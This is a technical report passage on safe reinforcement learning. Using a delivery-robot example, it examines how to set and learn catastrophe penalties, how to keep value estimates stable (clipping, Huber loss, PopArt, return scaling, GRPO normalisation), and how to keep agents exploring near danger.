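Massiani and colleagues show the problem with an even smaller example. The agent starts in a safe state and has two actions. The safe action earns 0, while the risky one earns 1 immediately but leads to a catastrophe on the next step. The discount factor is 0.1, so the catastrophe counts for a tenth as much as an immediate one would. The designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01. If the agent chooses only once, it may take the risky action with probability θ = 0.1, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

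With a penalty of C in place of the limit, the expected return is:

θ × (1 − 0.1C)

If C is below 10, the agent should always take the risky action, and if C is above 10, it should never take it. At C = 10, the bracket is 0 and every θ gives the same return, so a policy that always causes the catastrophe scores the same as one that never does, and the reward does not favour the permitted 10 per cent. The tie occurs at C = 10 whatever risk the designer allows, so the penalty does not reflect the limit.

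(In the paper's diagram, the safe action leaves the agent in the same state, so it would have to choose again at the next step. Counting these repeated choices lowers the permitted θ to 1 in 11, but the tie remains at C = 10.)

This is consistent with *strong duality*, a standard result for problems with a limit on expected cost. Strong duality guarantees that, for some penalty, at least one policy is optimal for both the penalised problem and the problem with the limit. Massiani and colleagues point out that other optimal policies for the penalised problem may break the limit. A learning algorithm may find any of the optimal policies, including one that always fails.

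The difficulty arises because the best policy under a risk limit may have to choose at random, like the robot that uses the stairs on 4 trips out of 9. A problem with only a reward always has a best policy without random choices, and mixing two actions can be optimal only if they are equally good. When the permitted risk is zero, the best policy doesn't need to mix actions, which is why the earlier theorem about avoidable catastrophes holds. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks where the designer allows some risk.

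Adjusting C during training only partly solves this problem. The algorithm can repeatedly move C above and below 212, so that the robot alternates between routes and its average fall rate is 5 per 1,000. But if the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the robot may fall at twice the permitted rate.

How much this matters depends on what the designer wants. Few operators would want a robot to choose the stairs at random to use up its allowance of falls. Those who object to that probably care about the harm from each fall, which a fixed penalty per fall expresses better than a limit. But if a regulator or a contract sets the limit, C can at best put the robot above or below it.

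### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* calls a policy safe if, from every state, it has the lowest possible probability of ending in an unsafe state. This definition doesn't require choosing how much reward to trade for lower risk, or setting a limit on risk. The task reward only matters for choosing between equally safe policies. The *Minmax penalty* is meant to be the smallest penalty that guarantees the optimal policy is safe in this sense, for any task reward within a given range.

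The formula uses two properties of the environment. The *diameter*, D, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. *Controllability* measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a starting state where their chances of a safe ending differ the most, and controllability is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs. The paper writes it as C, but this report uses κ to avoid confusion with the catastrophe penalty.

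If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be below:

the smaller of r_min and −(r_max − r_min) × D/κ

The penalty grows with D because the agent might gain more ordinary reward from a dangerous route when an episode can last longer. It also grows as κ shrinks. If the safer policy prevents only one catastrophe in 1,000 trips, the agent avoids, on average, only a thousandth of the penalty per trip by choosing it.

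The paper tests the formula on a chain of four states. Without randomness, the goal is two steps from the start, the unsafe state is one step away, and each step gives a reward of −1. The diameter D is 2 and the controllability κ is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 2, which equals the reward lost by walking to the goal. When actions have random effects, κ falls to |1 − 2p|, where p sets the amount of randomness. At p = 0.4, κ is 0.2, so dividing by it multiplies the penalty by 5. In this chain, a penalty based on the diameter alone led to less safe policies than one based on controllability alone.

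For the delivery robot, rewards run from −0.1 to 9.9, a range of 10, and the longest route has 30 steps. The two safest choices, the corridor and the dock, differ in risk by 0.001. The Minmax penalty is therefore 10 × 30/0.001 = 300,000. With this penalty the robot never leaves the dock, which is the correct result by *ROSARL*'s definition.

If the robot has to make the delivery, the smallest difference in risk is the 0.009 between the stairs and the corridor, so the penalty falls to about 33,000 and the robot takes the corridor. It would do so at any C above 212, because C had an upper limit only when the robot could stay at the dock. The tasks in the paper's theory are closer to this version, because the agent has to reach some ending, and in the paper's grid world the only safe ending is the goal.

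According to the theorem, any penalty larger than the Minmax penalty produces a safe policy, and any smaller one produces an unsafe policy, whatever the task reward. The robot is a counterexample to the second claim. When it is allowed to stay at the dock, a C of 10,000 keeps it there, even though that is far below 300,000. The Minmax penalty is better understood as a cautious upper estimate, and a particular task may need much less.

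The definition of controllability only works if it excludes pairs of equally safe policies, as the paper does in its four-state example. If the robot can walk on the left or the right side of the corridor with the same risk of falling, those two policies have a difference of 0, so under the literal definition κ is 0 and the formula gives no finite penalty.

### Estimating the Minmax penalty during training

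Calculating D and κ exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves, so *ROSARL* uses a shortcut. The algorithm records the lowest and highest rewards and value estimates it has seen so far. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with:

lowest value estimate − highest value estimate

If the lowest reward seen is smaller still, the algorithm uses that instead. It uses the gap between the two estimates in place of (r_max − r_min) × D and sets κ to 1. The paper argues that this also works in random environments, because accidents lower the value estimates and so increase the penalty.

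That feedback is strong when accidents are common. In the paper's grid world, the agent starts next to lava, and a random action replaces its chosen action a quarter of the time. States beside the lava get very low value estimates, which widen the gap and raise the penalty.

When accidents are rare, the feedback is much weaker. Suppose the delivery robot's lowest estimate, from early wandering, is −20 and its highest is 9.9. The algorithm sets the penalty at about 30. A 1 per cent chance of losing 30 lowers the expected return by only 0.3 points, while the stairs save almost 2, so the robot takes the stairs. An occasional fall barely changes a well-trained estimate, but some estimate would have to drop to about −200 before the corridor became the better choice. The formula gives its largest penalties when policies differ only slightly in risk, and setting κ to 1 removes that part of the formula.

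The experiments mostly involved more frequent danger. In the grid world, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step. Over 70 runs, large fixed penalties slowed learning and small ones led to unsafe policies, while the estimated penalty balanced learning speed and safety well. As the researchers raised the chance of a random action from 0 to 50 per cent, the algorithm learned larger penalties and the agent chose longer, safer paths. The agent still failed more often because it started beside the lava and could not fully control its movements.

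A harder test used a modified Safety Gym task, in which a simulated robot moves to a goal among hazards and any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. The researchers added the estimated penalty to a standard algorithm, TRPO, and compared this Minmax version with unmodified TRPO and two constrained methods with a safety-violation limit of 0. The other three methods earned high returns in short episodes that often ended in collisions. The Minmax version collided far less often and still learned to reach the goal, though with lower returns. The results are averages over ten runs. The main comparison does not include TRPO with a larger fixed penalty, so it does not show whether the estimate works better than a sensible guess.

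In a third task, with one large obstacle, random actions had little effect on failures or returns. A 2024 poster on *ROSARL* describes an agent that chose a short or a long safe path depending on the amount of noise. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep the central idea and set the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates. They stress that this method works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. This is convenient, but the method would still give the delivery robot a penalty of about 30.

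### Minimising risk or pricing it

If the agent minimises the chance of failure before anything else, the designer does not have to decide how many deliveries a fall is worth. Changing the task reward also cannot change how much risk the agent accepts, whereas doubling the step penalty did so when failure was a penalty in the reward. This approach suits tasks that the agent has to attempt and whose safest method is still reasonably efficient.

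Minimising risk first is hard to defend when a small gain in safety requires giving up a lot of reward. Suppose the robot must deliver and can also take a 190-step detour, on which it falls 0.9 times per 1,000 trips instead of once in the corridor. The detour earns 16 fewer points per trip and prevents one fall in 10,000 trips, so the robot gives up 160,000 points, or the reward for 16,000 deliveries, for each fall prevented. A robot that minimises risk first takes the detour anyway. *ROSARL* acknowledges that its agents are very risk-averse and that it treats every unsafe ending as equally bad. It suggests multiplying the penalty by a smaller weight for less serious accidents. But choosing that weight means deciding how much safety is worth, which the method was supposed to avoid.

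A designer who puts a price on the catastrophe makes that decision openly. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, which would at least give the parts a common unit. Governments already price small risks of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per death prevented. If one of the robot's points is worth a dollar, a fall causes $800 of damage, and 1 fall in 10,000 kills someone, then C should be 800 + 11,600,000/10,000 = 1,960. With that penalty, the robot takes the corridor, and the designer can use these figures to explain why.

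The calculation depends on accurate inputs. If 1 fall in 1,000 kills someone, C rises to 12,400 and the robot stays at the dock. Lowering C until the robot moves again would hide the risk without reducing it. Halving the corridor's fall rate, perhaps with a handrail or a slower gait, would make trips worthwhile for any C up to about 14,000.

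## Keeping value estimates stable under a very large penalty

The delivery robot's ordinary rewards range from −0.1 to 9.9, while the calculated penalty for a fall was 1,960. The learning algorithm has to fit both with the same updates. Training can therefore fail even with a penalty of the right size, because a single fall can undo what the robot learned from thousands of ordinary steps.

### How one catastrophe disrupts learning

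An algorithm usually trains its value estimates by reducing the squared error between the target and the estimate. If 255 steps in a batch of 256 have an error of 1 and the other, a fall, has an error of 1,000, the fall contributes 1,000,000 of the total loss of 1,000,255, or more than 99.9 per cent. The update depends on the errors rather than their squares, but the fall still contributes 1,000 of the summed error of 1,255, or about 80 per cent. If some of the ordinary errors are positive and others negative, they partly cancel and the fall's share is larger.

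Large targets disrupt the earlier layers of a neural network most. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that updates to these layers are proportional to both the error and the weights in the last layer. The error and the weights each grow with the targets, so doubling the targets makes the updates four times as large.

A rare penalty also makes returns noisy. If a catastrophe has probability q, the penalty's standard deviation is C·√(q(1 − q)), or roughly C√q. With C at 1,000, the corridor's penalty averages −1 per trip, with a standard deviation of 31.6. If the fall were ten times rarer and C ten times larger, the average would still be −1, but the standard deviation would be 100.

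The table compares this noise with the differences the robot has to detect.

| C | Corridor's lead over the stairs | Standard deviation of the stairs' penalty | Corridor's lead over the dock | Standard deviation of the corridor's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.79 | 30 | 6.69 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.09 | 99 | 5.99 | 31.6 |
| 5,000 | 43.1 | 497 | 1.99 | 158 |

A value of C near the middle of the workable range is easier to learn from than one near either end. Noise hides the corridor's small lead over the stairs when C is 300, just above the lower limit of 212, and hides its lead over the dock when C is 5,000. Even with C near the middle, the robot needs to fall many times before its averages are reliable.

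Suppose the robot keeps one estimate for each route and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new return. With C at 1,000, the corridor's correct value is 5.99. A fall there gives a return of −1,003, which pulls a correct estimate down to about −95. Raising the estimate back above 0 would take 26 successful trips. A robot that always picks the option with the highest estimate never makes those trips, because staying at the dock is worth 0.

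If the estimate for the end of the corridor drops too far, bootstrapping then lowers the estimates for the states before it, back towards the dock. Updates to shared network weights also lower the estimates for safe states, which the proofs about sufficient penalties don't account for. Suppose one weight contributes to the estimate for every position near the stairs, and the algorithm changes the weight by 0.01 times the error. An error of −1,000 at the edge lowers the weight by 10, so the estimate for every safe position nearby also falls by 10, which is more than a delivery is worth.

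van Hasselt and colleagues isolated the effect of rare, large targets with a small network that learned to convert binary numbers to integers. Most targets were between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. They tried a wide range of settings and repeated the experiment 50 times. Ordinary gradient descent did best with a small step size, which limited the damage from the large target but left the network learning almost nothing between one large target and the next. A designer who lowers the learning rate to survive falls can expect the same slow progress on deliveries.

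### Experiments on reward scale

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so any change in the result must come from the learning process. *Automated Vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning* (Ye, Zhang and Sun, 2018) tests the effect of this scaling on a simulated car that had to follow the car ahead. The car learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. It received −1 for a collision or for reversing, smaller penalties for jerky or very slow driving, and otherwise a reward of similar size for driving fast and staying close. With these rewards it learned to drive safely in about 800 episodes, but it learned almost nothing when the researchers multiplied them all by 100.

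Their explanation is that the larger errors caused updates so large that parts of the critic stopped responding to their inputs and the actor's outputs stuck at their limits. They cut the learning rate to 1 per cent of its former value and added a loss term that restrained the actor's weights. The car then learned in about 700 episodes. Since they made both changes together, the result doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

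An actor can also get stuck without a large penalty. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied agents that learn to control simulated bodies from images. In runs that never learned, the actor's outputs stayed near their limits, where changing the network's weights has almost no effect on the action. The most effective single remedy was to scale the features in the actor's next-to-last layer to a fixed length. Combined with other changes, this cut the average standard deviation between runs to less than a third across 21 tasks. If training fails, a designer should therefore check for stuck actions before concluding that C is too large.

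Rewards can also be too small. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) multiplied the rewards for DDPG by various constants. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. The effects differed between environments and changed with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. No single constant is therefore safe everywhere, but dividing every reward by 1,000 to make room for a penalty could stop an agent from learning.

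In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) changed the penalties for an agent that defends a simulated computer network. The original penalties are 0.1 or 1 for lesser harms and 10 when an attacker disrupts the most important server. The table gives average scores over 100 steps for 15 training runs of each version. All scores use the original penalties.

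| Penalties during training | Attacker that knows the network | Attacker that explores the network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| All divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| Only the two larger ones multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Against the first attacker, the scale made little difference to the final score. Against the second, dividing every penalty by 10 made the score two and a half times worse, although it did not change the best policy. The last row is harder to interpret because raising only the larger penalties changes the task. An agent can now reasonably accept more small losses to avoid a big one. Raising C alone changes the task in the same way, so a worse score on the old scale does not prove that learning has become unstable.

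The optimiser may explain why shrinking the penalties did more harm than enlarging them. Bates and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients (a gradient is how much, and in which direction, the loss changes as the weight changes). *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) found that in Atari games, Adam made updates of about the same size for all losses above roughly 1, but smaller updates for smaller losses.

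Adam gives less protection against a rare fall, which leaves the network intact but slows its learning for a long time. With the settings that Schaul and colleagues used, one gradient 100 times the usual size shrinks the ordinary updates that follow to about 30 per cent of their normal size. It takes around 2,300 more updates for them to recover to 70 per cent.

### Clipping, Huber loss and compressed targets

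The simplest remedies reduce the catastrophe penalty C before it reaches the network. They stabilize training, but they can also remove the reason for making C large.

**Reward clipping** replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings, relied on it. van Hasselt and colleagues object that clipping changes the task, because a ghost worth up to 1,600 points in *Ms. Pac-Man* then counts the same as a pellet. Schaul and colleagues compared scaling methods on 57 Atari games using a single value estimate, and clipping still gave the best average score, probably because collecting as many rewards as possible is a good strategy in most of the games. But they found that clipping makes some games, such as *Bowling* and *Skiing*, impossible to solve.

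For the delivery robot, suppose the code clips the delivery reward and the fall penalty, then subtracts the step penalties. The stairs are then worth:

−1 + 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × (the smaller of C and 1)

This is −0.01 when C is 0 and −0.02 for any C of 1 or more. The corridor is worth about −2, so staying at the dock is best whatever C is.

If the code clips the total reward for each step, rather than clipping each reward before adding them up, the last step of a delivery earns 1 instead of 0.9. The stairs are then worth 0.08 for any C of 0.9 or more, and the robot takes the most dangerous route. No value of C makes the robot choose the corridor in either version.

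**Huber loss** leaves the rewards alone and limits the effect of large errors. For an error e and a limit L, the loss is:

- e²/2 if e is between −L and L;
- L·(|e| − L/2) otherwise.

Beyond the limit L, the loss grows linearly, so an error of 1,000 has no more effect on the update than an error of L. With L at 1, the fall accounts for 1/256 of the summed error in the earlier batch instead of 80 per cent. DQN achieves the same effect by clipping errors to between −1 and 1.

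The drawback is that the estimate settles where the limited errors balance instead of at the average return. On the stairs, 99 per cent of returns are 9 and the rest are far below, so the estimate v satisfies 0.99 × (9 − v) = 0.01 × 1, which gives 8.99. The true average with C at 1,000 is −1.1. Because C does not appear in the equation, a penalty of a million would give the same estimate. The robot takes the corridor only if L is above about 220, and Huber loss provides much less protection at that level.

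Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole update when it is too large, has a related drawback. It leaves the fall's share of the update at 80 per cent and also shrinks the contribution of the 255 ordinary steps in the same batch.

**Compressed targets** pass each target through a function that grows slowly. Schaul and colleagues tested one that replaces a target x with √(|x| + 1) − 1 and keeps its sign. This turns 7 into 1.8 and −1,003 into −30.7, so the penalty is 17 times as large as the ordinary return instead of 143 times. Compression keeps returns in the same order when the environment has no randomness, but it can change which action looks best when there is risk, because the average of compressed returns differs from the compressed average. For a robot that learns from whole returns, compression raises the value of C above which the corridor beats the stairs from 212 to about 1,290.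 The robot does not retreat to the dock until C reaches about 3.3 million.

The table shows what the robot would learn with C at 1,000 if each method worked perfectly. The figures for compressed targets are converted back to the original scale.

| Method | Stairs | Corridor | Dock | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no changes | −1.1 | 5.99 | 0 | corridor |
| Clip delivery reward and fall penalty | −0.02 | −2.00 | 0 | dock |
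| Clip the total for each step | 0.08 | −1.90 | 0 | stairs |
| Huber loss with a limit of 1 | 8.99 | 7.00 | 0 | stairs |
| Compressed targets | 7.03 | 6.82 | 0 | stairs |

The loss would fall smoothly under all four modified methods, so a training curve would not show the problem. A designer who uses one of these methods has to recalculate the workable range of C under the modified rule, or at least check how often the trained agent fails.

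### Rescaling without changing the task

Dividing every reward by the same number preserves the ranking of policies. It reduces the largest errors to a size that works with the learning rate, but it also shrinks the ordinary errors by the same factor. If the designer divides the robot's rewards by 1,000, the reward is −1 for a fall, 0.01 for a delivery and −0.0001 for a step. The fall still accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the squared error in the batch, and the noise is just as large relative to the differences between routes.

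**PopArt**, the method from van Hasselt and colleagues, adjusts the scale during training. It keeps running averages of the target Y and of its square:

μ ← (1 − β)·μ + β·Y

ν ← (1 − β)·ν + β·Y²

σ² = ν − μ²

The network then learns to predict (Y − μ)/σ. The number β sets how quickly the averages change. Each time they change, PopArt adjusts the weights of the last layer so that the estimates, converted back to the original scale, stay exactly as they were. Without this step, a single fall would change the estimate for every state.

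PopArt updates its averages before the network learns from the new target, so no normalised target can be further from 0 than √((1 − β)/β), however large C is. With β at 0.0001, the limit is about 100. Suppose the robot's targets have averaged 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and a fall then produces a target of −1,000. On the old scale, the normalised target would be −503. PopArt first raises σ from 2 to about 10.3, which makes it −98. But this also shrinks a 2-point difference between the routes from 1 to 0.2 on the normalised scale, so the difference has less influence until σ comes down again.

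In the binary-number experiment, PopArt could use a step size ten times that of ordinary gradient descent, and performed much better. On 57 Atari games, PopArt without reward clipping matched or beat the clipped version on 32, with a median improvement of 0.4 per cent. The unclipped agent also learned to hunt ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which the clipped agent had no incentive to do.

Schaul and colleagues found a case where PopArt failed. In *Asterix*, the score counter returns to 0 when it reaches a million, giving the agent a reward of −1,000,000 on one step. This reward is unusually similar to a catastrophe penalty because it is rare, enormous and avoidable by stopping just short of a million. PopArt's scale jumped each time, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Schaul and colleagues attribute the collapses to how fast the scale changes. Another possible cause is that they capped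 σ at 1,000, so a target of −1,000,000 could reach the network as about −1,000, whereas the uncapped formula would have limited it to about −32.

Their own method, **return-based scaling**, stayed stable in the same game. It divides each error by a number σ, where:

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ)·E(G²)

R is the reward on a step, G is the return from that step, and the averages cover everything the agent has experienced. The discount factor γ has a variance because it counts as 0 on the last step of an episode. For the robot in the corridor, σ is about 2.4 if it has never fallen. If C is 1,000 and the robot falls as often as expected, σ is about 8.4, so dividing by σ reduces the error from about 1,000 to 120 when the robot falls.

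When the first fall happens, σ does not yet reflect it, so Schaul and colleagues calculate a second σ from the current batch and use the larger of the two. They also advise against scaling by the size of recent errors. During a long run without falls, the estimates improve and the errors shrink, so this scaling magnifies whatever error remains. In a simple test, it repeatedly caused errors to jump a thousandfold.

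Return-based scaling has nothing to tune and leaves the best policy unchanged. But it divides all errors by the same number, so the error from the fall still makes up the same share of the batch's total error. The scaling made no meaningful difference to average scores across the 57 games for an agent that had one value estimate and already used Adam.

More recent work standardises the rewards within each episode. Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, trained an agent to switch power lines off when they might start a wildfire. A line failure can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary hour of operation. After each simulated day, the algorithm calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that day's rewards and replaces each reward r with:

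(r − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The same learning rate then worked for networks with 54 and 138 connection points. In an extreme fire scenario on the larger one, the agent had 0.20 line failures per day, compared with 1.14 for the better of two fixed switching plans. The comparison shows that the whole system beats a fixed plan, but not how much the standardisation contributed.

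The formula has a serious drawback for catastrophe penalties, because standardised rewards add up to 0 in every episode, with or without a failure. If 23 hours have a reward of −1 and one has −1,000, the bad hour becomes −4.8 and the others 0.21 each. If C were a hundred times larger, these values would barely change. The agent can still learn which hours were worse than others in the same day, and since it discounts later rewards, it can learn to avoid actions that soon lead to a failure. But it gets little information about whether one day was better overall than another. If the delivery robot used this formula without discounting, every trip would total 0, whichever route it took and whether or not it fell.

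### Learning the catastrophe's probability separately

The remedies so far use one estimate for both deliveries and falls. With a categorical value target, the network instead predicts the probability of each return in a fixed set, such as 51 values spaced evenly from −1,010 to 10. The error in each probability cannot exceed 1, so a fall cannot produce an error a thousand times larger than usual. The value estimate is the average of the 51 values, weighted by their probabilities, and it can settle at the correct expected return.

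The drawback is lower precision. The values are about 20 apart, so the network has to represent returns of 7 and 9 as slightly different mixtures of −10.4 and 10. An error of only 0.002 in the probability of the lowest value moves the estimate by 2 points, which is the entire advantage of the stairs over the corridor.

A separate critic makes the division complete. One estimate, V, covers the ordinary rewards and never includes C. Another, P, covers the probability of a catastrophe. Without discounting, the target for P is:

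- 1 if the step ends in a catastrophe;
- 0 if the episode ends in any other way;
- P(s′) if the episode continues.

The agent chooses the action with the highest V − C·P. For the stairs, V is 8.9 and P is 0.01, and for the corridor, V is 6.99 and P is 0.001. These values give the same expected returns as before. A fall now changes V only through the lost delivery reward. The designer can also see each route's estimated risk and try another C without relearning either route's estimates.

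The noise remains, however. If a corridor trip counts as 1 when it ends in a fall and 0 otherwise, the outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.0316, and multiplying by a C of 1,000 gives 31.6 again. C also multiplies any error in P. If P for the corridor is too high by 0.001 and C is 5,000, the corridor looks 5 points worse than it is, and the robot stays at the dock.

If the two critics share a network, they can still interfere with each other. The errors in P are at most 1 and usually far smaller, so the errors in V may dominate the training of the shared layers. Schaul and colleagues studied this problem with an agent that had ten value estimates on one network, for five discount factors with clipped and unclipped rewards. Without scaling, the agent performed about as well as one with a single estimate. When they scaled each estimate's errors separately, performance rose sharply and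 all ten estimates became more accurate. The interference came from the difference in scale, which would also exist between a critic for rare falls and a critic for reward, although none of the ten estimates predicted a catastrophe. Using two separate networks avoids the interference but takes more computation.

### Group-normalised advantages

Language-model training often uses no value estimates at all. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one against the others. An answer with reward r gets an *advantage* of:

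(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The method is convenient because it adapts to any reward scale, but the division works poorly with a catastrophe penalty.

Suppose a group of eight has four successes with a reward of 1, three ordinary failures with a reward of 0 and one catastrophe. The table shows how the advantages depend on the catastrophe's reward.

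| Reward for the catastrophe | Success | Ordinary failure | Gap | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| −1 | 0.90 | −0.54 | 1.44 | −1.98 |
| −10 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.28 | −2.62 |
| −100 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.03 | −2.65 |
| −1,000 | 0.379 | 0.376 | 0.003 | −2.65 |

With a reward of −100, the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 33.3. The gap in advantage between success and failure shrinks from 2 to 0.03, so the model learns almost nothing about the task from the group. Ordinary failures also get a positive advantage, which makes them more likely.

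The larger penalty barely lowers the catastrophe's own advantage, which can't fall below −√7, or about −2.65. This is the PopArt limit with β at 1/8, because each answer makes up an eighth of the group's average. (Code that divides by 7 instead of 8 to calculate the standard deviation has a limit of about −2.47.) A penalty of −10 already brings the advantage to 99 per cent of the limit, so the main effect of increasing C further is to erase the difference between the advantages of success and failure.

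The limit also overrides the designer's judgement of how bad the catastrophe is. In a group with a very large penalty, the catastrophe is about 3 points below the other answers. In a group with no catastrophe and equal numbers of successes and failures, a failure is 2 points below a success. A catastrophe therefore counts for about one and a half times as much as an ordinary failure, whether C is 100 or a million. If all eight answers are equally catastrophic, every advantage is 0, so the model does not learn to avoid them.

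Calculating the mean and standard deviation over more answers raises the limit on the size of an advantage, which is √(n − 1) for n answers. With 1,024 answers, half of them successes and one with a reward of −100, the catastrophe's advantage is about −32 and the gap between success and failure is 0.31. Another option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the group of eight, the advantages are then 13 for a success, 12 for an ordinary failure and −88 for the catastrophe. This preserves the differences between rewards that the designer chose, but brings back the very large updates.

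The designer can also normalise the task reward and the catastrophe separately, which is the counterpart of using a separate critic. If the catastrophic answer counts as a failure at the task, the task advantages are 1 and −1. The catastrophe advantages are −2.65 for the catastrophic answer and 0.38 for the other seven. Adding the two gives 1.38 for a success, −0.62 for an ordinary failure and −3.65 for the catastrophe, so a success and an ordinary failure still differ by 2. These values do not depend on C, and the designer controls the strength of the deterrent by multiplying the catastrophe advantages by a weight before adding them.

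## Keeping the agent exploring near danger

An agent can learn to do nothing even when doing the task well would earn more reward. Early in training it fails often, and a large penalty pushes its average return far below that of staying idle. The agent then stops attempting the task, so it never gets the practice that would have made the task worthwhile.

### How the robot gives up

With C at 1,000, a skilled delivery robot falls on 1 corridor trip in 1,000 and expects about 6 points per trip. An untrained robot that falls on 1 trip in 10 expects:

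0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × (3 + 1,000) = −94

At its present skill, the robot does better by staying at the dock, which gives 0. It would benefit from leaving if it could learn to walk properly, unlike the robot that stays docked when C is 10,000.

The corridor yields a higher return than the dock once the robot falls on fewer than about 1 trip in 144. If practice halves the fall rate every 100 trips, the robot needs about 385 trips to reach that rate and loses roughly 10,900 points before then. A skilled robot would recover that loss in about 1,800 trips. But an ordinary learning algorithm compares the returns of single episodes, which don't include the value of future improvement, so the comparison doesn't favor accepting the early losses.

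Most algorithms keep some random actions so that the agent continues to explore. If the robot tries the corridor in 1 episode out of 20, its 385 practice trips take 7,700 episodes. In practice it may take longer, because most algorithms randomise individual steps, so a robot that leaves the dock by chance can turn back on the next step. Algorithms that directly adjust action probabilities also learn slowly from rare choices. If the robot leaves the dock with probability p, the usual update for that choice is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5.

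More randomness can make the problem worse. If extra noise raises the fall rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, the corridor's average return drops from −94 to −195. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) describes a similar problem in a task where a simulated robot arm had to press a button. With one method, which explored by adding noise to the policy network's weights, the arm kept hitting the box around the button and losing reward, and most of the final policies avoided touching anything. Another method had managed the original task, but when the researchers greatly increased the collision penalties, it also produced policies that never touched the button.

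Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, designed a driving reward to avoid this trap. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, and a collision ends the episode with a penalty of only 1. They kept the penalty small so that, early in training, it would not punish the car for starting to drive. A car that covers more than 1 per cent of its route before crashing scores higher than a parked car, if it breaks no other rules. As the car improves, it has more points to lose by crashing, but the total loss can never exceed 101 points, which may be far too little for a serious accident.

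Large penalties do not always discourage exploration. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), a penalty for bad finger collisions sped up learning. Without it, the agent spent much longer exploiting a simulator flaw that let it push its fingertips into the piano. Both versions ended up playing with the fingertips. An untrained piano agent could avoid the penalty by playing properly, whereas the untrained delivery robot can avoid falling only by staying at the dock.

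A larger penalty may also have little effect. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 in an obstacle-avoidance task, but the agent's clearance and rate of safe success were indistinguishable from those with the original penalty.

### States beyond the danger

Ending the episode can also cut off experience, even without a penalty. Suppose the route to a customer crosses a ledge that takes 20 steps, and an untrained robot has a 1 in 5 chance of falling at each step. If a fall ends the episode, the robot reaches the far side on only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, of its attempts, so it learns almost nothing about the rest of the route. If someone put the robot back on the ledge after each fall, it would eventually get across in every episode.

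Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, studied both the benefits of ending episodes early and this drawback. They begin with a deterministic task that has a fixed number of steps and a limit on total cost. To turn it into an *early-terminated decision process*, they keep a running total of the cost. The task is unchanged until the total exceeds the limit, at which point the episode ends and the agent receives a terminal reward, r_e.

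They prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy for the new task is also the best safe policy for the original one, where "safe" means staying within the limit. A safe policy never triggers the early termination, so it has the same return in both tasks, while an unsafe policy gets r_e plus whatever rewards it collected before the episode ended. If the best safe policy earns 7 and an unsafe one can collect 12 before termination, any r_e below −5 is enough.

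Like the earlier proofs for avoidable catastrophes, this one assumes no randomness, so it does not cover the original delivery robot.

Ending episodes early can also reduce how much the agent has to learn. Sun and colleagues consider a forbidden region that the agent cannot leave once it enters. If 400 of 1,000 states are forbidden, early termination lowers their bound on the reward lost during learning by a factor of about 1.7. This compares worst cases, so the saving on a particular task may differ.

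To show the drawback, they mapped where a randomly moving agent went in an area with strips of lava. The agent explored widely when it ignored the lava, but covered a much smaller area around its starting point when lava ended the episode. An algorithm trained on this narrow experience has to extrapolate to the rest of the area.

Sun and colleagues' remedy is a *context model*, a small recurrent network that reads the last few states, actions and rewards. It passes a summary to the actor and the critic of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The idea comes from methods that train one agent on many tasks. Sun and colleagues treat each starting state as a different task, hoping that what the agent learns from one will carry over to others.

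The experiments tested the method in mazes 16 units wide, with episodes of 32 steps. The agent started in the centre and received a reward of 30 for each step at a target on the right-hand edge and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. Touching lava ended the episode with r_e = −10. Wandering for a whole episode gave a total of only −3.2, so the agent had no incentive to seek the lava.

| Method | Successes in the easy maze | Successes in the hard maze |
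|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CPO, a constrained method | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
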